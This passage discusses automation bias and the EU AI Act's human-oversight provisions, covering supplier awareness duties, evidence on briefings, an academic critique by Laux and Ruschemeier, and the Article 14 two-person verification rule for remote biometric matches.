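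If suppliers meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual or a short briefing, the experiments suggest that little will change. The briefing reduced one kind of error among students and neither kind among professional crews. But the article does not limit suppliers to briefings. They could, for example, display the system's confidence, which would help people interpret the output and is better supported by evidence.

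Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. They question whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of requiring awareness of it. Working conditions do seem to matter, judging by the students who were held accountable for speed, and a supplier can't control what a hospital measures. Regulating the risk directly would also be difficult, because an authority would need to know how often people err without the system, and few studies have measured that.

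Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance from their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate verification is important because pairs who shared a screen did no better than individuals. But two people working separately could still accept a wrong match for the same reason, because both start from it.
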